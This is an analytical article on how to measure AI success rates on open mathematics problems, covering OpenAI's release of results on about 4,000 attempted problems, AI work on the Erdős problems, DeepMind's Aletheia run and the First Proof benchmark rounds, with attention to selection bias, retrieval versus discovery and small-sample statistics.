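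The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI had heard and how much it prompted its model. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that word of the pair's method had reached OpenAI, which then used its model to finish the work with a single prompt. OpenAI says that it heard only that problems had been resolved, and that it gave many prompts to many groups of agents.

The difference matters for measurement. If OpenAI learned only that a problem had been solved, the result is a real discovery on a problem chosen with inside knowledge. If the drafts influenced the model's training, there would also be some contamination, which outsiders can't check for because the drafts were private and the training data still is.

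### The success rate on 4,000 problems

On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October it released the proofs in 722 manuscripts, organised into 372 groups of results. This time the company also disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

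The release departed from Brown's rule, because most of the 372 results would not individually have changed anyone's view of AI progress.

The success rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
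| Any published group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution only | about 234 | 5.9% |

The 722 manuscripts average almost two per group, so dividing 722 by 4,000, which gives 18%, counts some successes more than once.

The 5.9% counts only full solutions. That makes it the right figure for a mathematician who needs a conjecture settled, but it leaves out partial results, which can also be important. One of these concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver of possible locations. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026)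 quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for the result.

The 9.3% success rate for all 372 groups also mixes different kinds of trial, because OpenAI said that the zeta result did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the zeta result needed far more computation than the others.

The known mistakes in the proofs have little effect on the rate of full solutions. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. If all three withdrawn proofs had counted as full solutions, the rate would fall from 5.9% to 5.8%. Even if all 17 proofs were invalid, it would still be 5.4%.

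Sampling error is also small. If the 4,000 were a random sample of open problems, the 9.3% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, or slightly more because some of the successes depend on one another. For example, the model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has solutions, relies on two other new results from the same release. The much larger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI has grounds for treating the 4,000 as a random sample.

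### What the 4,000 leaves out

OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions "statistics about the number of attempted problems" but doesn't explain how the company chose the problems. Staff might have picked ones that looked suitable for AI, which would raise the success rate. Or they might have collected questions in bulk from papers and problem lists, including vague ones and ones that hardly any method could solve, which would lower it.

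The success rate may vary a lot within the 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, the results include apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, its success rate on them was 18%, and the other 3,500 problems produced 282 successes, a rate of about 8%. OpenAI may have done better on the most important problems, even if they are harder, because it spent more on them, or because famous problems have clearer statements and more literature for a model to draw on. The ranking may also favour the kinds of problem that AI models handle well, since AI models made it.

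The second gap is that OpenAI has not listed the roughly 3,600 problems with no published result. With a full list, other developers could run their models on the failures as well as the successes, which nobody could do when comparing Fable with Astra. Mathematicians could also see whether the failures cluster in particular fields, which would be more useful to them than an average over all of mathematics.

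A third unknown is how many attempts the model got at each problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That statement describes the successful attempts, so OpenAI could still have run the same prompt several times and published the attempt that succeeded. If every problem had the same chance of success, the chance per attempt would be 9.3% with one attempt at each problem and about 1% with ten.

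The cost figures also leave out failed attempts. OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The model attempted nearly 11 problems for each result. If failures took as much computation as successes, each published result took about 32 hours of thinking, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, though failures may well have taken more.

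On the same assumption, all 4,000 problems together would have used at most about 80 billion tokens, less than the 130 billion that OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes alone. The same internal model therefore produced hundreds of other proofs with far fewer tokens each. The 9.3% success rate applies to these smaller attempts, and forecasters can infer little from it about what the model could do on any of the failed problems with 10,000 agents.

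About 91% of the attempted problems led to no published result, so Marcus (2026) overstated his complaint in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* when he wrote, the day after the release, that "we know nothing about the failure rate". His criticism of the procedure was stronger, because OpenAI described it too vaguely for him to tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or used Lean to check and revise its work.

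### Where the 45% came from

Leech and colleagues call 372 out of 4,000 (9.3%) "insanely impressive" but note that it is lower than the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difference almost certainly reflects a different test rather than a steep drop in performance within weeks.

For the 45%, they cite a social media post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer. The post's identifier dates it to 23 September, two days after OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 problems. In that announcement, the words "pace of its progress" link to a part of the Navier–Stokes page labelled as being about open maths problems, the internal model and Astra. The 45% therefore most likely comes from a comparison of the two models on a set of open problems that OpenAI put together. This is an inference, and it doesn't establish which problems were in the set, how many there were,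 or how many attempts each model got.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the earlier set was smaller and easier. If it was part of the 4,000, and OpenAI published all its successes, it can't have contained more than about 827 problems, because 45% of 827 is already 372. With 200 problems in it, the model would have solved 90 of them and 282 of the other 3,800:

(90 + 282) / 4,000 = 9.3%, with a rate of 7.4% on the other 3,800.

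The 200 is invented, but the calculation shows that both percentages could be right for the same model. A company tracking a model's progress during training also has good reason to use problems that are neither hopeless nor trivial, since those show improvement most clearly.

Extra attempts could produce the same gap. If a model had a 9.3% chance of solving any given problem on each independent attempt, six attempts would give it a 44% chance of solving it. Real problems vary in difficulty, and repeated attempts help little with problems that are far too hard for the model, so reaching 44% would take more than six. A looser definition of success is a weaker explanation, because the 9.3% already includes special cases and other partial results.

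Until OpenAI's set is identified, the 45% can't be used as a success rate for open problems in general, and comparing it with the 9.3% doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

The share of attempted problems that a model solves is also easy to confuse with the share of published solutions that a computer can check. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and in November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, put the share of papers with computer-checkable proofs at about 45%. Both figures cover only published successes, so a model could solve 1% of the problems it tried and still have Lean proofs for every solution.

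### The advisory group's recommendations

A week before the October release, a group of mathematicians had asked for most of the missing information. OpenAI had approached several of them about setting up an external advisory board. They decided instead to form an independent body, the nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

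The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations appeared on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Much of the document is about helping people understand the proofs, for instance by citing earlier work properly and paying for mathematicians to study the results. Several recommendations would also help people measure what a model can do.

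| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of the 372 |
| Publish the time taken and estimated cost for each result | Gave estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Translate proofs into Lean as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%, with more to follow |
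| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems |
| Explain how the problems were chosen | Gave no explanation in its announcement |

The last two rows come from a single recommendation for companies that release many results at once. It calls for a separate document covering the failures on problems "of comparable difficulty" and how the company selected its problems. The phrase "of comparable difficulty" is useful because a company could make its success rate look bad by including thousands of hopeless problems, or good by leaving out the hard ones, so readers can't learn much from a bare total. OpenAI's 4,000 is a large improvement on August, when the only figure for the number attempted was a rumour, but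 it doesn't show how many of the failures were on problems comparable to the ones solved.

The ten published prompts and summaries are also limited evidence about the other 362 results. A random ten would give a rough idea of how much help the model typically got, but OpenAI may have picked the most interesting or the tidiest, which would make them another selected sample.

OpenAI openly rejected the request to stop testing on proprietary models. It argued that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields, and said it was working to release the model responsibly. The argument is reasonable, since a developer can hardly learn what a new model can do without trying it on hard problems. But while the model stays internal, outsiders can't rerun it on the 4,000 problems or on a list of their own, so they have to rely on what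 OpenAI chooses to disclose about the model's failures.

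## The Erdős problems and the counting of failures

Outsiders can count a model's failures when the list of problems is public and anyone can pay to use the model. The best-known such list in mathematics is Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of questions by Paul Erdős, who scattered thousands of them through papers and letters before his death in 1996. Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved or forgotten. In early 2023 he started a list for his own use, and he put it online mainly so he could reach it from anywhere, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By August 2026 it held 1,217 problems, 565 solved and 652 open.

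The problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other parts of mathematics, so a success rate on them probably overstates how well the models do in mathematics generally. A bigger difficulty is that Bloom labels a problem "open" whenever he doesn't know of a solution, and no one can know everything published on more than a thousand problems. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025 the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, and some of the solutions were already years old.

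Whether a problem counts as solved is not always clear either. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (2026), a thread started by Franz Huschenbeth, Bloom wrote that for many problems this is "somewhat of a matter of taste". For example, someone may have proved a statement for all large numbers, leaving a finite but enormous calculation for the rest.

### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to search the literature on an Erdős problem and found a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to look for others. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, an OpenAI-led paper from that November, lists ten problems whose published solutions Sawhney and Sellke (2025) located this way, and ten more on which they found notable partial progress.

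Sellke's first announcement called the ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found references, he wrote, and open "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil's post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

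GPT-5 had done retrieval, which means finding a solution that somebody has already written down, whereas discovery means working out a solution that the model has no access to. Bloom called the model's literature search "already useful and impressive enough", and Sawhney and Sellke point out that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that turned out to be solved already. But ten retrievals are almost no evidence of how often GPT-5 can solve an unsolved problem.

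Retrieval is easy to recognise when the model cites the paper, but when it writes out a proof without a citation, the user has to search the literature to find out whether the model retrieved the proof or found it independently. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333 and said that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto said it was the second time he had made this mistake.

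Lean can't distinguish retrieval from discovery either, since a proof copied from a 1977 paper passes the same check as a new one. There is also a middle case, in which the model seems to work out an answer that was already in print. One AI answer to Problem 397 was a simple counterexample, and people later noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have derived the counterexample or absorbed it in training. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism" in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

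Problem 281 is even harder to classify. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao described GPT-5.2 Pro's solution as "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open mathematical problem, and judged the proof rather different from earlier ones. Feng and colleagues list 281 among the AI results that turned out to be redundant with the literature, but elsewhere in the same paper they count it as an autonomous solution. Both classifications are defensible because the result was already known but the proof was apparently new.

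### A public record of failed attempts

Tao posted his warning about unreported failures on Mastodon on 17 January 2026. He qualified the success rate of 1 or 2% by writing that the successes were "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end of the difficulty spectrum" and did not yet mean the median Erdős problem was within reach. Bloom and his co-author quote Tao as saying "Successes are announced and failures are not" in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians.

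Tao also keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* summarises the wiki's caveats, including that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have never had serious study. A problem may therefore have stayed unsolved for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

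A public list makes the reporting bias worse in one way, because many people try the same problems. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and 100 users each try once, independently. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A user who succeeds posts the proof, and those who fail move on to another problem. A reader who hears only about the proof will greatly overestimate how likely a single attempt is to succeed, even though no company has hidden anything.

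The record that Tao recommended, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, tries to keep those other attempts. It was Paata Ivanisvili's idea, and Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven document attempts on both Erdős problems and questions from MathOverflow, a site where professional mathematicians ask each other for help. Most of the attempts use GPT-5.2 Pro. "Solved" on the site means only that the model claimed a solution. Reviewers then add their own labels:

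| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | The argument contains a mistake |
| Technicality | It answers the problem as worded but not as intended |
| Trivial | It follows at once from known remarks or standard results |
| Known | It reproduces a known result or counterexample |
| Partial | It makes some real progress |
| Plausible | It looks promising but is incomplete or unverified |
| Accepted | A reviewer has verified it, with a citation |

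Two other labels mark attempts that nobody has reviewed yet. The labels "technicality", "trivial" and "known" are useful because an answer with one of them can still be correct, and a less careful tally would count it as a success.

The record still depends on people choosing to submit their attempts, and it includes only the strongest models. A recorded failure is also a failure with one particular prompt. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Tao's 1 or 2% could be too low for users who know this trick, and too high for the list as a whole if contributors mostly picked problems that looked promising.

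### DeepMind's run on 700 problems

Google DeepMind avoided both kinds of volunteering by trying every problem that Bloom's site listed as open. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700. On Tao's advice, they published the results of each stage.

Aletheia checks its own answers in ordinary language, and it passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Human mathematicians couldn't settle 12 of these, for instance because the question was too open-ended. Of the other 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.

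Most of the 63 solutions were worthless as mathematics, because in 50 of them Aletheia had solved a version of the problem that Erdős clearly didn't intend, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition. More often a technical term had two accepted meanings, and nobody had told Aletheia which one the site used. On Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question, but outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated the problem in a 1995 paper.

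That left 13 answers correct in the intended sense. In the January 2026 version, Feng and colleagues found eight of the 13 already in the literature. Aletheia had pointed to the existing solution for five of these, and had apparently worked out the other three before people found them in print. The remaining five seemed to be new, though three of them solved only part of a problem.

The number of new solutions kept falling. It was nine before the team finished its literature search, the longest step. By August, Quanta Magazine was reporting four new solutions and nine old ones, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also gives four. Feng and colleagues had warned that their count was at best an upper bound, because a literature search can never prove that a solution is new.

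| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems | Share of the 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by Aletheia's own checker | 212 | 30% | – |
| Graded right or wrong by people | 200 | 29% | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% | 31.5% |
| Correct in the intended sense | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new, January count | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Apparently new, later count | 4 | 0.6% | 2% |

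The same week of work gives a success rate of 31.5%, 6.5% or 0.6%, depending on what counts as a success and what it is divided by. The 31.5% is the share of answers without a mathematical error, among those that Aletheia itself had already rated as promising. A mathematician deciding whether to read Aletheia's answers needs the 6.5%, which means reading about 15 answers for each one that is correct in the intended sense. A forecaster estimating how often the agent could settle an open Erdős problem needs the 0.6%.

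The shares of 700 are minimum figures because nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker rejected. If 1% of those were correct in the intended sense, the count would rise from 13 to about 18.

Some of the 700 problems were never really open, so the denominator is also slightly wrong, but removing the nine known cases only changes 4 in 700 to 4 in 691, which is still 0.6%. Mislabelled problems affect the count of successes much more. Suppose that 50 of the 700 already had published solutions. Aletheia would then have succeeded on 9 of those 50, or 18%, and on 4 of the other 650, or 0.6%. Mislabelled problems would make up 7% of the list but 69% of the successes. The 50 is invented, but whenever a model finds old solutions more easily than new ones, mislabelled problems will be overrepresented among its successes, so a success on a problem labelled open is a reason to suspect the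 label.

The team's experts thought that none of the five new solutions would have made a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise. The best, on Problem 1051, led to a paper after mathematicians and AI generalised it together. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had been open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a second DeepMind team ran a different agent, which writes its proofs in Lean, on 353 open Erdős statements. It resolved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The Lean proofs removed any doubt about correctness, but counting the results was still difficult. The 353 statements were the ones volunteers had already translated into Lean, and they included variants and separate parts of the same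 problem. Bloom and his co-author note that the nine belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. Two of the seven are still open.

### How many problems AI has solved, and which are left

At the end of January 2026, Feng and colleagues listed eight Erdős problems that language models had fully solved on their own, including Problem 281, and three that they had partly solved. Around the same time, Scientific American reported a looser count of about 100 problems that AI tools had helped reclassify as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions.

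*Erdős problems in the AI era*, a tracker of the catalogue's database, gives a rough upper limit on the number of problems AI had newly solved by 17 October 2026. It recorded 177 problems changing from open to resolved since September 2025. That count includes problems solved by humans or in old papers, so the number newly solved by AI must be well below 177. However, the tracker recorded no changes in the first half of October, so the count did not yet include the hundreds of proofs OpenAI released on 6 October.

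The count also depends on how important the problems are. Many of the problems that AI solved had been forgotten until the website revived them, and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. There were exceptions, most notably the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model settled in May. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Bloom's rough estimate that by August AI had solved three to five problems as significant and difficult as the 68 he picked for that benchmark. By 29 October, 17 of those 68 also had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release.

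Each solved problem leaves the open list, and the easy ones tend to go first. Bloom hoped for this when he built the site, expecting modern methods to clear away the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". It also means that the list gets harder for each new model, just as OEIS Open would if Adamczewski dropped its resolved conjectures. Take 600 open problems, of which a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 60 and no chance on the rest. Its first run solves 12 on average, or 2%. Bloom marks those 12 as solved, somebody runs the same model on the 588 that remain, and so on. After ten runs only about 6 of the 60 are left, and the eleventh run solves

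6.4 × 0.2 / 546 ≈ 0.2%.

A better model tested at that point could score below 2% and look worse than the first one did.

New problems partly offset this. Between September 2025 and October 2026, 177 problems left the database's unresolved list, 6 came back, and about 176 new ones joined, so the total only rose from 640 to 645. More than a quarter of the later list may therefore be problems that nobody could have tried in an earlier run. To compare a 2026 model with Aletheia, one would have to run it on the 700 problems of December 2025, including those solved since, and then check whether it had simply found existing answers.

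## First Proof and tests built from unpublished solutions

First Proof, a series of tests that eleven mathematicians started in February 2026, uses questions that came up in mathematicians' own research and that they have solved but not yet published. Experts can grade a model's attempt because an answer exists, but the model can't look the answer up. Testers also don't have to check for old answers if the only people who know them have kept them private.

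The organisers also wanted a test that AI companies didn't run themselves. In *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (Howlett, 2026), organiser Daniel Spielman of Yale complained that almost all papers about people using language models come from the companies that make the models, which he said "comes across as a bit of an advertisement."

### The February trial

On 5 February the group posted ten questions online with encrypted solutions, which it unlocked late on 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, small results proved on the way to a bigger one, and each had a proof of about five pages or less.

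Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose the ten questions in *First Proof* from about 20 that they tried on public models from Google and OpenAI over a few weeks. They kept a question only if no model found an earlier answer that they hadn't known about, the models could restate the question from a one-page description, and the contributor agreed to release a short proof on time.

Just before the release, First Proof tested its questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The best answers were correct only for questions 9 and 10, and both were close to existing work. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024. The answer to question 10 was better than the solution by Tamara Kolda, who had contributed the question, but she then found the answer's main idea in an older paper. For question 1, Martin Hairer had once posted a brief sketch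 of a proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a full proof. Three of the ten questions therefore had relevant material online, even though First Proof set out to avoid published answers.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that he and his colleagues believed six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. By 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave the number as at least five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and said that the official commentary and other people's analysis had persuaded the company that its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

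The five came from a model still in training, with help from OpenAI staff and ChatGPT. An OpenAI researcher said the model solved problems 9 and 10 at first and at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and they passed work between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

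How much the extra attempts helped depends on how reliably staff could recognise a correct proof, and the mistake over problem 2 suggests they couldn't always do so.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, the agent it had run on the Erdős problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it solved six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) without human help. This count follows the majority view of the experts they consulted, who disagreed only about problem 8. If all these judgements are right, the two companies together solved eight of the ten problems, but neither solved more than six.

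The trial couldn't produce a success rate for AI systems in general, because anyone could take part and nobody had to report a failure. The organisers also did no formal grading. They found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and couldn't always tell how much of the work people had done, according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*.

### The second round, from March to June

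For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves and paid experts to grade the answers (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

The problems, collected from March to May, had proofs that ran to at most eight pages and needed some nonstandard insight. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data. Each also wrote a statement in advance about how new the argument was and how hard the problem had been. A referee checked every human proof.

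In late April the contributors tried the problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates because the models had found results in the literature that led quickly to a solution. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems. The organisers made the final choice by balancing fields, locations and the contributors' sense of difficulty.

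Testing ran from 28 May to 1 June. Entrants could use only publicly accessible models and had to allow the organisers to publish their code, outputs and logs. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without further human input. First Proof ran the systems on machines it had rented. Three of the four entrants were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

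Grading took place from 4 to 8 June. Thirty mathematicians reviewed the answers under randomly assigned animal names, with two or three referees for each answer. They could rate an answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a reject. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. The editors then settled on one rating for each answer, and the top two ratings counted as a pass.

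| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

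Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because server errors at OpenAI stopped it from answering problem 6. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. Timeouts corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its score may understate what it can do.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil six or seven and ChatGPT four or five because some answers were borderline between minor and major revisions.

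### Which distortions the design removes

Because the solutions are unpublished, a model can't find the answer by searching, which was the main difficulty with the Erdős problems, but it can still find a similar proof. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands and rephrased it so that his published proof wouldn't apply directly. Three systems solved the problem by adapting that proof, and ProofCouncil copied parts of it almost line by line without citing it. Schwartz had written beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Solving problem 2 therefore shows skill at adapting a proof, which is useful to mathematicians but easier than finding the idea.

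Nobody could choose the problems after seeing the results, whereas OpenAI could when it selected its ten results in August. Model failures did slightly influence the list in the April trial. If the organisers had kept the two problems they dropped and ProofCouncil had solved both, its score would have risen from 6 out of 10 (60%) to 8 out of 12 (67%).

Entrants also couldn't hide their failures, because First Proof published all 39 answers with the referees' reports, including Momus's nine rejections and ProofCouncil's $951 run on problem 4, which produced no proof. Each system had one run with no human input, so nobody could pick the best of several attempts by hand. A harness may still try many approaches internally, but the selection is automatic and the cost figures include every approach.

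### What a known solution gives away

Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that their first ten questions came from "the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on". This is too strong, because mathematicians also work on questions they never answer. First Proof can't use those, and leaving them out probably raises the scores.

The format also gives the model information that a researcher wouldn't have. Problems 2, 4 and 6 of the second round asked for a proof of a stated result, and problem 10 stated its result as fact, so in all four the model knew which answer was correct. Knowing this can save a lot of work. On problem 1, which left the answer open, Momus spent its effort trying to prove the wrong one. Even when the answer is open, anyone who knows the rules of the test knows that a short proof exists. That makes persistence more worthwhile, as did the rumour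 that led OpenAI to work on the Millennium problems.

Other choices made the test harder than everyday research. The organisers asked for problems that needed nonstandard insight and dropped those that followed easily from the literature, although mathematicians also prove many routine lemmas. Contributors knew that AI systems would attempt their problems, and some may have picked ones they expected a machine to find difficult. It isn't clear whether, overall, the scores are higher or lower than AI systems would get on the lemmas mathematicians ordinarily prove.

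The statements written in advance show that human effort poorly predicts a model's success. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months on the work behind problem 6, and two systems solved it with essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth solved problem 4 in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system came close to solving it. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested as an explanation that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. She said it was unclear whether they were harder.

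### How much ten problems can show

Even if the ten problems were a random sample, a score of 5 out of 10 would give only a rough estimate of the underlying success rate. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%. A model with a true rate of 19% would get five or more right only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 81% would get five or fewer right about as rarely.

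| Passed out of 10 | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 9 | 55% to 99.7% |

Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side of 50% would take roughly 96 problems. The intervals also account only for chance in which problems were included, not for how volunteered, solved problems differ from ordinary ones.

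Comparing systems on the same problems is only slightly more informative. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed (3 and 5), and ChatGPT passed one that ProofCouncil never got to answer, which doesn't establish which is better. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT passed exactly the same five problems, although the harness cost 41 times as much. Even the gap between ProofCouncil, which passed six problems, and Momus, which passed one, is less conclusive than it looks. ProofCouncil passed all five problems on which their results differed, but two equally good systems would split 5–0 in one direction or the other once in 16 times.

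The organisers said the first round's ten questions were too few for a benchmark, since a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. They called the second round a formal benchmark, although it was no larger. Finding problems may not be the main obstacle, since Castelvecchi reports that the ProofCouncil team received 30 within days of asking mathematicians for practice problems. Grading is harder to expand, because it took 30 specialists to grade 39 answers. Williams described the job to Scientific American as "kind of a painful, thankless task".

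### Which systems entered

The rule on public access kept out Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large AI company to enter the second round, though Anthropic donated money. The results therefore don't measure what the best models inside the companies could do. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge mathematician who had worked on the Erdős problems, said he would have liked to see those models tested.

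Williams answered that the project is meant as a public service and so needs to test models that the public can use. The rule also lets outsiders rerun the test, because both the code and the models it calls are public. First Proof can prevent entrants from hiding failures, but entering was voluntary, so a company that expected a poor score could stay away and leave its system untested by First Proof.

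### The third round in October

Anthropic did enter the third round, for which the organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the organisers now accepted problems with proofs of up to 12 pages and graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores could range from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. The organisers used negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

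| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five problems, so it was right on 30% of the list and on 60% of the problems it answered. A mathematician who would have to check every answer may care more about the 60%. Readers can see both figures because First Proof recorded the refusals, but a company testing in private could drop those five problems and report only the 60%.

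The press release from First Proof (2026) says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous round. That implies ProofCouncil scored seven in the earlier round, but the editors' verdicts in June give it six, perhaps because of the missing answer to problem 6. OpenAI's rise from five to seven is weak evidence of progress by itself. If both of its models had a true success rate of 60%, their scores on two sets of ten problems would differ by two or more about half the time. The problems and the grading scale also changed between rounds. The fall in OpenAI's cost from $117 to $36 is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a few pass-or-fail verdicts.

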